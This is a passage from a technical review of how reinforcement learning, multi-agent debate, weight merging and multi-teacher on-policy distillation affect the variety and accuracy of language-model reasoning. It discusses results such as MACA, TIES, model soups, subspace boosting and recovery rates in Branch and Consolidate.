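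In another experiment, Kim and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-3B on the same kind of puzzle. Correct answers made up 90% of the reward and correct formatting the other 10%. Accuracy rose from almost zero to about 58% over 250 training steps. Self-questioning and conflicts between perspectives also became more common, although neither was directly rewarded. Shifts of perspective increased until about step 160, then declined as the model learned to reach answers with fewer of them. Attempts to reconcile different views hardly increased.

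Prior training on dialogue also helped. Kim and colleagues fine-tuned some models on conversations between several characters and others on monologues, using the same problems and correct answers for both. After 40 steps of reinforcement learning, the Qwen model trained on dialogue reached about 38% accuracy, compared with 28% for the one trained on monologues. For Llama-3.2-3B, the figures after 150 steps were 40% and 18%.

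All of this concerns variety within a single solution. Reinforcement learning can also reduce a model's coverage over many attempts, so each solution may contain more perspectives while the solutions become more alike.

### Whether the dialogue reflects separate reasoning

A model that has learned from human conversations could write "Wait, that can't be right" by imitating them, while the same underlying process produces every voice. The judge's success with human debates doesn't rule this out, because those debates had real speakers, and it is still in dispute whether separate reasoners produce a model's text.

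The steering experiment is better evidence because changing a feature inside the network changed its accuracy. The conversational style is therefore connected to how well the model reasons. But expressing surprise may simply lead the model to check its work again, which would help a single reasoner too. Strengthening the feature added an average of nearly six checks per solution. In a statistical analysis by Kim and colleagues, checking and the other problem-solving habits they measured did not account for most of the effect on accuracy. Something else may have contributed, but the analysis doesn't establish that it was separate perspectives.

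Steering also activated a wider range of features related to personality and expertise. But text with more outbursts and changes of tone would probably activate such features even if one process wrote it all, so this is weaker evidence than it sounds. Kim and colleagues take no position on whether the reasoning is a discussion among simulated people or one mind's simulation of such a discussion.

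Even separate models can argue without changing their positions. In *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, Qian (2026) had groups of two or three models debate 50 political and social questions. Models told to be friendly reported strong agreement in 71% to 96% of replies, while those told to be hostile did so in 10% to 19%. Yet the models' final answers matched their first in 92% to 97% of comparisons. The arguments did have some effect. After a challenge, one model's most likely rating of its earlier position fell from "completely agree" to "mostly agree" in 46 of 55 cases, although it kept the same answer.

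Qian's questions have no correct answers, and the experiment doesn't look at voices inside one model. On mathematics problems, debaters can have the opposite fault and give way too easily. *Debate, Train, Evolve* (Srivastava, Bi and colleagues, 2025) reports that in 28% of debates among three copies of a small model, a debater adopted another's wrong answer without adding any reasoning. In both cases, the amount of argument in the text is a poor guide to how firmly the models hold different positions. It is probably at least as unreliable for a single model that writes all the parts.

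### Rewarding consensus or keeping dissent

Srivastava and colleagues trained a student to match the consensus answer of a debate, without checking whether that answer was correct. On GSM-Plus, a harder version of GSM8K, one round of this training raised the accuracy of six models by an average of 8.9 points. The trained single models were 2.4 points more accurate on average than three-model debates. A second round improved accuracy little and often lowered it.

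The reward also includes a bonus for short solutions, which can favour one correct method over another. With the paper's settings, a 120-token solution gets about 0.07 more reward than a 180-token one. If the two methods start equally likely, the best policy under a KL penalty would favour the shorter one by about 37 to 1. Training may stop well before reaching those odds, but it still pushes the student towards the shorter method.

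MACA, the method in *Self-Improvement of Language Models by Post-Training on Multi-Agent Debate*, goes further by training the model against minority answers. Three copies of the model debate for two rounds, and solutions that reach the majority answer count as good. The most effective versions of MACA make these solutions more likely relative to the minority's, even when the minority is right.

MACA had a large effect on disagreement among three copies of a 2-billion-parameter Qwen model on GSM8K:

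| Outcome of the debate | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| All three copies agree | 13.4% | 43.4% |
| No agreement | 45.6% | 19.8% |
| Unreadable answers | 13.8% | 0.6% |

Some of this change came from the model learning to finish more answers within the experiment's 256-token limit rather than from settling disagreements, although the paper also found gains without the limit. Coverage also improved, with pass@20 on the MATH benchmark rising by up to 22.4 points, so the model became more consistent without losing its ability to find correct answers. None of these figures measures how many methods the model used.

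*SMAGDi* (Aluru, Malik and colleagues, 2025) keeps the losing side of a debate in the training data. Five copies of Llama-3.1-8B argue in the roles of lawyer, scientist, mathematician, ethicist and historian. Following an earlier method, *MAGDi* (2024), *SMAGDi* represents the debate as a graph in which each response is a node and the links show which responses influenced others. The student consists of two 3-billion-parameter models, one that breaks a question into smaller questions and another that answers them.

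Part of the training loss compares a correct chain of reasoning, with score s⁺, and an incorrect one, with score s⁻:

max(0, 1 − s⁺ + s⁻)

The loss is zero only when the correct chain scores at least one point higher than the incorrect one, so the student learns to reject incorrect reasoning. When a minority of debaters is right, such as when two answer 24 and a third correctly answers 27, SMAGDi treats the minority's solution as a good example, whereas MACA trains the model against it. However, SMAGDi isn't designed to keep its two student models different, and another part of the loss makes their internal representations more similar.

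The student pair scored 74.6% on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions, and 66.1% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, compared with 84.2% and 76.4% for the debate. Aluru and colleagues describe this as keeping 88% of the debate's accuracy. Random guessing would score 50% on StrategyQA, and the pair kept about 72% of the debate's advantage over that baseline. A single 3-billion-parameter student trained on the debaters' combined predictions did worse, scoring 62.7% on StrategyQA and 63.0% on MMLU, but it was half the size of the pair.

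Among the methods that train on debates, only MACA has been evaluated by directly counting how often the trained models still disagree, and its purpose is to make them agree. Srivastava and colleagues measured accuracy and how far the student had moved from its starting policy. Aluru and colleagues reported accuracy, and Luo and colleagues reported both accuracy and scores for reasoning quality. The steering tests by Yi and colleagues do not measure how often the agents disagree on their own. The methods that keep alternative or dissenting solutions in the training data therefore still lack a test of whether the student keeps producing such solutions.

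## Experiments on averaging the weights of several models

Weight merging needs no further training, so it takes far less compute than distillation. However, simple merging has no loss function that compares the merged model with the originals, and no step checks whether any one model's way of reasoning has survived.

### Averaging, adding and choosing between changes

Plain averaging sets each parameter of the merged model to the mean of its values in the original models, which must have the same architecture. Averaging can fail when networks do the same job with their weights arranged differently, as in the earlier two-layer example. Networks trained from scratch may have this problem because their neurons can be in different orders. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) explains that fine-tuning from a shared checkpoint avoids the problem because corresponding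 neurons keep related roles.

Task arithmetic, the method in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (2022), combines the changes that fine-tuning made to each model's weights. Each model's update is its fine-tuned weights minus the starting model's weights. The method sums these updates, multiplies the sum by a chosen factor and adds the result to the starting model's weights. For n models, a factor of 1/n gives the plain average of their weights, and a factor of 1 applies every update in full.

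Two updates may push the same parameter in opposite directions. TIES, one of the methods that Skorobogat, Roth and colleagues (2025), in *Subspace-Boosted Model Merging*, compare, tries to resolve such conflicts. It drops the smallest changes in each update, finds the direction with the larger total change for each parameter, and averages only the changes in that direction. In this example, two specialists change one parameter in the same way and another in nearly opposite ways:

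| | First parameter | Second parameter |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics update | +0.40 | +0.30 |
| Code update | +0.40 | −0.28 |
| Plain average | +0.40 | +0.01 |
| Sum | +0.80 | +0.02 |
| TIES | +0.40 | +0.30 |

Averaging and adding both keep the change that the specialists share, but their opposing changes to the second parameter almost cancel out. TIES prevents this cancellation by keeping only one of the conflicting changes to each parameter. Here it keeps the mathematics specialist's change and discards the code specialist's, which was nearly as large. Another method, Consensus Merging, is designed to remove changes that matter to only one task.

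### Comparing a merged model with an ensemble

According to an earlier calculation, merging models with similar weights should roughly average their outputs. The natural test is to compare the merged model with an ensemble of the same models.

Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Model soups*, fine-tuned the image model CLIP 72 times on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, using different training settings. Their "uniform soup" averages the weights of all the models. Their "greedy soup" starts with the most accurate model and tries adding the others one at a time, keeping each only if accuracy on held-out images does not fall. It kept five of the 72. The ensembles average the models' logits instead of their weights:

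| | Accuracy on ImageNet | Average accuracy on five sets of less familiar images |
|---|---|---|
| Best single model | 80.4% | 47.8% |
| Uniform soup | 80.0% | 51.5% |
| Greedy soup | 81.0% | 50.8% |
| Ensemble | 81.2% | 50.8% |
| Greedy ensemble | 81.9% | 49.4% |

The greedy soup's accuracy on ImageNet was within a percentage point of both ensembles', and it needed only as much computation as one model. In tests on pairs of models, the soup's accuracy tracked the ensemble's when fine-tuning used a small or moderate learning rate. The ensembles did better at high learning rates, which move models further from their starting point.

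Wortsman and colleagues derive an approximation for the gap between the two. If the second model has a share α of the mix, then

soup's loss − ensemble's loss ≈ ½ α(1 − α)(V − C)

Here C is the curvature of the soup's loss along the line between the two models. V measures how unevenly the models' logits differ across the answers to which the soup gives high probability. V can only raise the soup's loss relative to the ensemble's, and it is close to zero when the two models are similar or the soup puts nearly all its probability on one answer. A soup can therefore match an ensemble most easily when the members have little disagreement to preserve.

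A weight-averaged model can match an ensemble's accuracy without matching its probabilities. When Wortsman and colleagues combined 20 models that differed only in their random seed, ensembling them improved calibration, but averaging their weights did not have the same effect.

Kiss, Muntag and colleagues (2026), in *BUMP*, compared the predictions directly in a harder case, using pairs of wide image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 from different random starting points. They reordered one network's neurons to line up with the other's before averaging the weights. The single networks were about 94.96% accurate, their ensemble 95.79%, and the best weighted average of their parameters 95.16%. Averaging therefore gave about a quarter of the ensemble's gain in accuracy, and the averaged network's probabilities still differed substantially from the ensemble's.

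The second network seems to have contributed almost none of its own answers. Kiss and colleagues examined mixes with 90% of the first network's weights and 10% of the second's. When such a mix corrected one of the first network's mistakes, the second network had the right answer 67% of the time, compared with 65% for an unrelated third network. Moving the first network's weights the same distance in a random direction did not improve accuracy, so the second network's weights did help. Kiss and colleagues suggest that these weights sharpened the first network's existing decisions.

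These results support the prediction, at least for accuracy, when models share a starting point and have not moved far from it. *On the Emergence of Cross-Task Linearity in the Pretraining-Finetuning Paradigm* (2024) reports similar behaviour inside networks. When a model receives two updates, its internal features are approximately the sum of the features in two models that each received one. The prediction becomes unreliable as models move apart. Song and Zheng's upper limit on the extra loss from averaging grows with the square of the distance between the models, as does the error in the earlier calculation. Even when the prediction holds, the merged model gives no measure of how much its members disagree, and neither does a student with a single output.

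### Shared changes crowd out individual ones

Soups combine models trained for the same task. Merging models trained for different tasks is harder, and it gets harder as more models are added. Skorobogat and colleagues attribute this to "rank collapse".

The update to one layer is a matrix. A standard technique, singular value decomposition, splits it into independent directions and gives each a strength, called its singular value σ. The stable rank measures how many directions matter:

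stable rank = Σ σᵢ² / (largest σ)²

An update with 25 equally strong directions has a stable rank of 25. If one direction is five times as strong as each of the other 24, the stable rank is slightly below 2.

Skorobogat and colleagues measured the stable rank of weight updates in the sixth layer of an image model, where the maximum possible rank was 768. Updates from single specialists had a stable rank of about 25. When they merged 14 specialists, the merged update had a stable rank below 5 with task arithmetic, TIES and Consensus Merging alike.

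A simplified case shows why this can happen. Suppose each update has two equally strong directions, one shared by all the specialists and one unique to that specialist. Adding 20 updates makes the shared direction 20 times as strong and leaves the strength of each individual direction unchanged. Averaging them keeps the shared direction at its original strength but reduces each individual one to a twentieth. The stable rank falls in both cases from 2 for a single update to 1.05 for the merged one.

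The measurements fit this explanation. The largest singular value was about four times as large after merging 20 models as after merging four, close to the fivefold increase expected for a fully shared direction. Skorobogat and colleagues also compared the updates of four specialists and found that many directions mattered to all four.

Their repair, Subspace Boosting, raises the weaker singular values of the merged update to the level of a stronger one. They tested it on groups of 8, 14 and 20 image-classification tasks. These are the average accuracies for the smallest of their three models:

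| | 8 tasks | 14 tasks | 20 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 48.3% | 57.3% | 56.1% |
| Separate specialists | 90.5% | 89.5% | 90.4% |
| Task arithmetic | 69.7% | 65.0% | 60.3% |
| Task arithmetic with the repair | 83.1% | 75.8% | 66.4% |
| With the repair and updates scaled by layer depth | 85.6% | 80.8% | 77.2% |

For 14 tasks, the repair increased recovery of the specialists' gain from 24% to 57%, and scaling the updates by depth as well increased it to 73%. For 20 tasks, task arithmetic alone recovered 12% of the gain, and adding both the repair and the depth scaling increased this to 62%.

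The merged update therefore still contained much of what the specialists had learned, but too weakly to have much effect. The repair cannot restore a change that has cancelled out completely. It also doesn't separate the specialists again, because decomposing a merged update doesn't show which model contributed which direction. Even with the repair, accuracy still falls as more models are merged.

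### Why some combinations fail

A merged model's average accuracy can hide the loss of a whole skill. Cao, Ran and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study and Theoretical Explanation on Task-Level Model-Merging Collapse*, fine-tuned language models for eight text-classification tasks and merged the eight specialists. Plain averaging of the Qwen2.5-7B specialists reduced accuracy only from 96.0% to 94.5% at judging the sentiment of film reviews, but from 88.0% to 63.2% at recognising duplicate questions and from 78.9% to 19.7% on a test of what pronouns refer to.

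Cao and colleagues tried five merging methods, and performance tended to drop on the same tasks with each. In a statistical test, they found a very strong effect of the task and no significant effect of the method, though DARE, which randomly drops parts of each update, did much worse than the other methods on several models.

They also merged all 28 pairs of Qwen2.5-3B specialists to find out what predicts a failure. Four measures of conflict between the updates, including how often they had opposite signs, did not significantly predict the loss. The distance between the specialists' internal activity on the same text predicted it for every method except DARE. With only 28 pairs, the test could have missed a weak effect of sign conflicts, but cancellation of individual parameters is probably not the main reason for these failures.

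Cao and colleagues explain the result with a geometric limit. If the internal activity of two specialist models differs by a distance Δ, no single model can be closer than Δ/2 to both. This limit applies only if the merged model has to resemble both specialists on the same inputs, so it doesn't rule out keeping each specialist's skill on that specialist's own inputs.

As the earlier calculation suggested, adding updates works best when each one affects only the inputs for its own task. *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space* (Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard, 2023) calls this property weight disentanglement and identifies it as the crucial factor in the success of task arithmetic. Ordinary task arithmetic doesn't ensure this property, because it applies every update to every input.

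*Training-Free On-Policy Distillation* (Yang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) instead chooses each layer's weights to reproduce each specialist's outputs on the inputs that specialist normally receives. The method estimates these inputs by running each specialist on its own solutions, then calculates the weights directly without training. If the specialists' inputs lie in entirely separate directions, the merged layer can reproduce every specialist exactly. If the inputs have the same statistics, the best solution is an average of the specialists' weights.

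They tested this on mathematics and code specialists made from Olmo 3 7B. Simply adding the two updates produced a model that did worse than the mathematics specialist on the 2025 AIME. With the calculated weights, the merged model scored 50.0% on the 2024 AIME, the same as the mathematics specialist, and 84.1% on a coding benchmark where the code specialist scored 86.0%.

A single set of weights can therefore hold two specialists' strengths when their inputs are different enough. Keeping both strengths is harder when two models solve the same geometry problem by different methods. The input is the same for both, so a layer in the merged model has little basis for treating the methods differently until the solution shows which one is in use.

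### Merging a model with its earlier self

Merging can also increase variety when one of the models comes from an earlier stage of training. *Controlling the Diversity-Quality Trade-Off of LLMs by Merging Models* does this by combining layers rather than averaging weights. It takes the lower layers, which process the input first, from an aligned model and the higher layers from its base model, the version before alignment. Moving the boundary between the two sets of layers changes the balance between diversity and quality.

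The paper tested LLaMA 2 and Qwen 2.5 models with about 7 billion parameters on translation, summaries, stories and dialogue. Each model generated ten outputs for each of 500 inputs per task. In almost every case, the merged models' outputs varied more in meaning than the aligned model's. This variety generally fell towards the aligned model's level as more layers came from that model. Some merged models also varied their wording more than either original model. Reversing the order of the layers usually produced less varied wording.

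In translation and summarization, the merged models offered a better balance of quality and varied wording than changing the sampling temperature of either original model did, so the added variety in those tasks did not simply come from worse text. The paper did not measure quality for stories and dialogue, so some of the added variety there could come from errors.

Dang, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models*, used averaging to recover coverage lost during fine-tuning. They trained Gemma-2-2B and Qwen-2.5-0.5B on 30,000 mathematics problems for ten passes through the data. As in the experiments by Nguyen and colleagues, coverage peaked early and then declined while single-attempt accuracy kept improving. They then equally averaged the weights of the checkpoint from the end of the first pass and a later checkpoint. Coverage recovered almost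 completely, and single-attempt accuracy also improved.

The operation is simpler than it sounds. If the early weights are w₀ and the later weights are w₁, then

½w₀ + ½w₁ = w₀ + ½(w₁ − w₀)

The merged model is the early checkpoint plus half of the weight change from later training. Both checkpoints come from a single training run, and the layer-joining method likewise combines two stages of one model. Both methods can restore some of the range that an earlier version had, but that is not the same as preserving the differences between separately trained models, such as an algebra specialist and a geometry specialist. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) traced the loss of variety in Olmo 3 to the model's weights, not to the format of its written reasoning, so changing the weights is a reasonable way to address it.

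Dang and colleagues could not get the same coverage by raising the sampling temperature. They explain the difference with an upper limit on coverage across a set of problems:

average pass@k ≤ 1 − (e² + v)^(k/2)

In this formula, e is the average error rate on one attempt, and v is the variance of the success rate across problems. Fine-tuning reduced e but increased v, because the model became very likely to solve some problems and very unlikely to solve others. Raising the temperature reduced v but increased e. Averaging the checkpoints reduced both. The limit can be very loose. For the earlier model that always solves 60 of 100 problems and never solves the rest, the limit on pass@16 is 99.9%, but the true figure is 60%.

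*Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo* (2026) states that a mixture of models cannot be more accurate on average than its best member. With a suitable balance between the two checkpoints, the merged model had higher single-attempt accuracy than either one, so it was not behaving like a mixture.

Merging nearby models approximates averaging their logits, which can produce such a gain. Suppose two checkpoints each give the right answer a probability of 0.5 and two wrong answers probabilities of 0.45 and 0.05, but disagree about which wrong answer is more likely. Averaging their probabilities would leave the right answer at 50%. Averaging their logits, which gives the normalized geometric mean of the probabilities, would raise it to 62.5%, because each wrong answer has a low probability under one of the checkpoints. Dang and colleagues did not compare their merged model with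 an ensemble of averaged logits, so this explanation remains untested.

They also fine-tuned a larger model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on 114,000 problems with solutions by DeepSeek-R1. Its coverage on the 2024 AIME did not fall during training, but its improvement slowed. Averaging checkpoints from the third and fifth passes again increased both single-attempt accuracy and coverage. Neither measure shows whether the merged model used more methods on the same problem.

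## Experiments on distilling specialists into one model

In multi-teacher on-policy distillation (MOPD), the combined model writes answers and a specialist grades them token by token, whereas weight merging involves no such comparison with the specialists. Released models trained with MOPD include DeepSeek-V4 and MiMo-V2-Flash. In 2026 experiments, plain versions of MOPD recovered between 30% and 138% of the specialists' gains, so some combined models outperformed the specialists.

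### How one round of training works

The developer copies one checkpoint several times and trains each copy in a single domain, such as mathematics, code or tool use. These copies are the specialists. Another copy becomes the student. Each training prompt has a domain label, and one round of training goes as follows:

1. The label sends the prompt to the specialist for that domain.
2. The student writes a response.
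3. At every position in that response, the specialist computes its own probabilities for the next token. It doesn't write a response itself.
4. Training adjusts the student's weights to bring its probabilities closer to the specialist's. The next round uses the updated student.

For a prompt x in domain d, the loss at position t of the response y is usually a reverse KL divergence:

KL(p(· | x, y₁…yₜ₋₁) ‖ q_d(· | x, y₁…yₜ₋₁))

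Here p is the student's distribution over the next token and q_d is the specialist's. Suppose the student is starting a geometry solution and gives "Draw" a probability of 0.8 and "Let" 0.2, while the specialist gives them 0.4 and 0.6. The loss is 0.8 log₂ 2 + 0.2 log₂ ⅓, or about 0.48 bits, and it falls to zero when the student's probabilities match the specialist's. The loss doesn't depend on whether the final answer is correct. *Motif 3* (2026), a report on a model distilled from seven specialists, describes turning off automatic answer checking for this stage.

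Developers differ in how much of the specialist's next-token distribution they use. *DeepSeek-V4* describes comparing probabilities over the whole vocabulary. In *M3OPD-Reasoner* (2026), the specialist returns probabilities only for its most likely tokens. In *Motif 3*, it returns only the probability of the token the student chose. *M3OPD-Reasoner* also leaves out responses that reached the length limit, since grading them would push the student towards text that no finished answer contains. Cui and colleagues had a similar problem with long, repetitive responses.

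### Recovery rate and token overlap

The recovery rate uses average scores and counts each specialist only in its own domain:

recovery rate = (student − starting model) / (specialists − starting model)

Liang, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Branch and Consolidate*, also measure how similar a student and a specialist are before and during training. At each position in the student's text, they list each model's 32 most likely next tokens and calculate the share that appears on both lists. If 24 tokens appear on both, the overlap is 75%. The measure doesn't compare probabilities, so two models can have an overlap of 100% and still differ in which token is most likely.

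Reverse KL should be less effective when overlap is low, because a student learns little about continuations to which it gives almost no probability, as Tang and Yang found with invented facts.

### Six specialists and a 97% recovery rate

Liang and colleagues worked with a model built on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. They trained six specialists from it, for instruction following, perception, general reasoning, reasoning in a particular domain, business understanding, and business tasks that require using tools. Each specialist went through large-scale fine-tuning on examples and then reinforcement learning. The researchers compared several ways of combining the six:

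| Method | Recovery rate |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on the specialists' correct responses | 10.7% |
| Equal averaging of weights | 24.1% |
| Task arithmetic | 37.1% |
| TIES | 42.3% |
| Plain MOPD | 30.0% |
| IM-MOPD | 79.8% |
| New recipe, before refinement | 91.3% |
| Full recipe | 97.0% |

*No Pain, More Gain* (Kim, Jang and colleagues, 2026) introduces IM-MOPD, the strongest earlier method. The method starts the student from an equal merge of the specialists. During distillation, it adds more of a specialist's weight changes whenever the student lags in that specialist's domain.

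These percentages make the differences look larger than they are. The specialists' average score was 73.67, only 3.57 points above the starting model's 70.10, so the gap between IM-MOPD and the full recipe is about 0.6 points on a 100-point scale. Plain MOPD did badly partly because its score on business tasks with tools fell 3.6 points below the starting model's. If that score had stayed at the starting model's level, plain MOPD's recovery rate would have been 17 percentage points higher.

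Dividing the full recipe's gain in each domain by the specialist's gives these rates:

| Domain | Share of the specialist's gain |
|---|---|
| Perception | 155% |
| Instruction following | 97% |
| General reasoning | 92% |
| Business understanding | 90% |
| Domain reasoning | 85% |
| Business tasks with tools | 84% |

The student's surplus in perception makes up for shortfalls in other domains. If each domain were capped at 100%, the overall rate would be about 91%, which is still high, and no domain lost most of its gain. However, four of the six domains have only internal benchmarks, so outsiders cannot repeat those tests.

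### What each part of the recipe contributed

To find out which parts mattered, Liang and colleagues changed one at a time and repeated the main stage of training, which recovers 91.3% with everything in place:

| Part of the recipe | Replacement | Recovery rate |
|---|---|---|
| Student starts from a merge | Student starts from the shared checkpoint | 71.4% |
| Prompts that the specialist solves and the starting model fails | Random prompts | 77.4% |
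| Repeating prompts that the student fails | No repeats | 85.3% |
| Equal weight for each specialist | Equal weight for each token | 60.7% |
| Frozen copy of the merged model as an extra teacher | No extra teacher | 60.8% |
| Loss covers the specialist's top 32 tokens and the remaining probability | Top 32 tokens only | 74.3% |
| Reverse KL | Forward KL | 44.6% |

The merge averages the starting model with all six specialists. Alone, it recovers only 24% of the gain, but it increases overlap with every specialist by 2.5 to 6.5 percentage points.

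Weighting matters because the domains produce responses of very different lengths. The starting model's responses average 5,400 tokens on business tasks with tools and 1,100 on perception, so if every token counts equally, a prompt from the business domain has about five times the influence of a perception prompt. Yet under this weighting the student scored lower than the starting model on business tasks with tools, so the extra influence did not help that domain.

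The frozen copy grades prompts that the starting model could already solve. Without it, the student kept drifting away from its merged starting point.

Random prompts produced lower loss and higher overlap than selected prompts, but a lower recovery rate. The student and specialist probably agree on most random prompts already, so the student has little to learn from them. Closer agreement between the two models therefore doesn't guarantee that the student has gained the specialist's abilities.

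The drops in the table add up to more than 91.3 points, so the parts depend on one another and the result cannot be split into separate contributions from each. Small differences should also be read with caution, because a change of 0.1 points in the average score moves the recovery rate by almost 3 percentage points.

A short refinement stage raised recovery from 91.3% to 97.0%. General reasoning was the only domain where the student had recovered less than half of the specialist's gain on a small validation set, so the researchers averaged the student's weights with that specialist's and trained for ten more updates. The new merge had reduced overlap with the domain-reasoning specialist, so they brought that specialist back as a teacher too. They used a frozen copy of the student as the teacher for the other domains. General reasoning rose from 96.9% to 99.6% of the specialist's score,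 while business understanding and domain reasoning each fell by about a point.

### When merging alone was enough

Xie, Friedman and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Self-Distillation for Multi-Teacher Capability Merging*, got much better results from merging. They used four models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters and trained specialists using only reinforcement learning. One group of three specialists covered mathematics, instruction following and database queries. The other covered household tasks, online shopping and database queries, all of which require many steps of action.

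The best merges recovered an average of 99.0% of the specialists' gain on Qwen3-8B and 87.3% on Qwen3-1.7B over the two groups. Across all four models, merging recovered 96.6% in the group with mathematics and 87.9% in the group with three similar kinds of task. That fits the earlier prediction that adding updates works best when they affect different inputs.

MOPD had no consistent advantage over simpler distillation. On Qwen3-8B, it recovered 97.9% and 99.3% in the two groups, while fine-tuning on the specialists' successful responses recovered 98.2% and 99.0%. MOPD needed about 15 times as many GPU-hours for training in one group and 23 times as many in the other. These ratios exclude the compute used once to generate the specialists' responses.

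The same kind of fine-tuning recovered only 10.7% in *Branch and Consolidate*. Part of that difference may come from the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. Xie and colleagues tuned the rate separately for each method and found that learning from the specialists' text needed a rate about five times as high as learning from the student's own text. Liang and colleagues used one rate for every trained method, which probably put fine-tuning at a disadvantage.

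Tuning also affects how merges compare. The 99.0% figure comes from a search over many methods and coefficients that used validation scores to pick the winner. On those validation tasks, an equal average of the three Qwen3-8B specialists recovered only 54% of the gain in one group and 50% in the other. The winning merges added most of the updates closer to full strength. Liang and colleagues used fixed settings for task arithmetic and TIES. Their equal average included seven models, so it kept only a seventh of each specialist's update instead of a third.

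Comparing only equal averages therefore gives 24% against 50% to 54%, a much smaller gap than 42% against 99%. The gap is still substantial, but the number of specialists could explain some of it.

### Does distance from the shared start explain the difference?

Liang and colleagues attribute the difference to how far specialists have moved from their shared checkpoint. Reinforcement learning alone tends to keep them close to it, while large-scale fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning can move them much further from it. The earlier mathematical analysis also predicted that merging would get worse as this distance grew.

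Huang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *TRAIN4MERGE*, tested this idea for distillation by training three specialists from Qwen3.5-9B to operate a mobile phone. The specialists had almost equal scores but had moved different distances from the starting weights. Each taught a separate student that began from the original model, which had succeeded in 62 of 351 attempts:

| Specialist's training | Distance moved | Specialist's successes | Student's successes | Recovery rate |
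|---|---|---|---|---|
| Examples only | 2.271 | 80 | 70 | 44% |
| Examples, then reinforcement learning | 1.765 | 82 | 75 | 65% |
| Reinforcement learning only | 0.528 | 82 | 85 | 115% |

Recovery fell as distance increased, even between the two specialists with identical scores. But the experiment had only three specialists, and the gap between the best and worst students was 15 successes. The specialists had also learned in different ways, so something about learning from examples, other than distance, could have made the specialists that did so harder to copy.

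Reinforcement learning also had an advantage when Huang and colleagues distilled three specialists into one student, combining phone operation, geometry problems and locating items on a screen. The student's recovery rate was 138% with specialists trained by reinforcement learning, compared with 85% with specialists trained on examples. The two students' average scores were closer, at 60.0 and 59.0. The specialists trained on examples had made larger gains, so their student had more to recover.

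Token overlap and the distance between weights are not interchangeable. In the phone experiment, the specialist whose weights had moved least began with slightly lower overlap than the other two, but its student's overlap rose fastest. Overlap also does not explain the results within *Branch and Consolidate*. The paper's second test used five specialists based on Qwen3-4B, with only public models, data and benchmarks. The average starting overlap was lower than in the first test, 73% against 78%, yet plain MOPD recovered 71% of the gain instead of 30%. The new recipe's lead over IM-MOPD was also smaller, 97.5% to 94.1%.

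Specialists trained first on examples and then by reinforcement learning can also merge well. In *Strong Starts, Simple Recipes*, Chang, Wu and colleagues (2026) merged five such specialists in tasks that combine text and images. An equal merge that also dropped and rescaled part of each update recovered 74% of the specialists' gain before any distillation. Fifty MOPD updates increased this to 92%.

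However, two of those specialists had already learned from examples in several domains, and the better of the two achieved about 80% of the same gain without merging. There was therefore less to combine than the number of specialists suggests. In a second test with four narrower specialists, the merged model was still a better starting point than the strongest single specialist, scoring 1.4 points higher after 100 updates.

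How much the choice of divergence matters may also depend on how far the student starts from its teacher. In Liang and colleagues' experiment, forward KL lowered recovery by 46.7 percentage points, and they report that it spread the student's probability over more tokens. In Chang and colleagues' experiment, it lowered the average score by only 0.4 points. The earlier theory predicted little difference between divergences when the student starts close to its teacher and can match it.

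Xie and colleagues also replaced the 1.7-billion-parameter specialists with 8-billion-parameter ones but kept the same small student. MOPD's recovery rate fell from about 97% in both groups to 77% in one and 73% in the other. Fine-tuning the student on the larger specialists' responses recovered 93% and 99%, but lowered its scores on other tasks by 9 and 15 points, compared with 2 and 3 for MOPD.

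Distance is therefore a plausible cause of poor recovery, especially for on-policy methods. But distance alone doesn't explain the gap between the merging results, because the amount of tuning and the number of specialists also differed. A cleaner experiment would train specialists by one method, save versions that differ in distance but have similar scores, and give every way of combining them the same amount of tuning.

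### Outside the training distribution

All these recovery rates come from tasks within the specialists' domains. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization Limitation of On-Policy Distillation for Post-RL Consolidation*, also tested students on harder problems and on tasks that combine skills. Students based on Qwen3-8B reached 96% to 103% of their teachers' scores on the kinds of problems they had trained on. On the harder problems and combined tasks, they scored 2% to 16% below the base model, which had no specialist training.

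The experiments used three collections of mathematics problems, from school arithmetic to competition level. Specialists trained by reinforcement learning lost 11.4 points on competition problems. Students distilled from one of these specialists lost an average of 8.6 points, so distillation passed on most of the loss. Students distilled from several specialists lost 11.2 points.

The way Wang and colleagues classified benchmarks makes some loss likely on those outside the training distribution. They counted a benchmark as inside only if all three specialists kept more than 97% of the base model's score on it. On every other benchmark, at least one specialist had got worse, and a student that imitates that specialist would probably get worse too.

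The researchers then replaced the specialists with Qwen3-32B, a larger model that was generally better than the base model on the competition problems as well. Its students still scored 3.7% below the base model outside the training distribution. This loss was much smaller than with the specialists, but a more capable teacher did not fully prevent it when the training problems were narrow.

Results improved further when the researchers kept the larger teacher and trained on a mixture of 90% school arithmetic and 10% problems from OpenR1, a broader collection. The student then beat the base model on all five benchmarks and matched its teacher's pass@8 on two years of AIME competition problems. The added problems bring the training data closer to competition mathematics, so this result is better evidence that broad coverage helps than that the student can generalize from a narrow set.

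Another remedy was to have the base model grade some of the student's responses to coding prompts while a specialist taught the student school arithmetic. Accuracy on the 2025 AIME rose from 60.8% to 67.5%, slightly above the base model's, and accuracy on school arithmetic fell by only 0.18 points. The base model's role here is similar to that of the frozen teacher in Liang and colleagues' recipe, and both results suggest that distillation should include some protection for the student's existing abilities.

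### Tasks that need several skills at once

Wang and colleagues had stronger models teach skills to student models, then tested the students on tasks that needed two skills together, such as long coding problems, which combine coding with work on long documents. Those two skills came from different teachers, while code and tool use shared one. The students scored 18% to 24% below the best teacher on the combined tasks.

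Their results relative to the base model were mixed:

| Skills combined | Test | Base model | Student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code and tool use | SWE-bench Verified | 6.63 | 8.05 |
| Mathematics and long documents | DocMath | 55.38 | 60.63 |
| Mathematics and long documents | GSM-Infinite | 50.88 | 49.75 |
| Code and long documents | LongBench-v2 Code | 44.00 | 44.00 |

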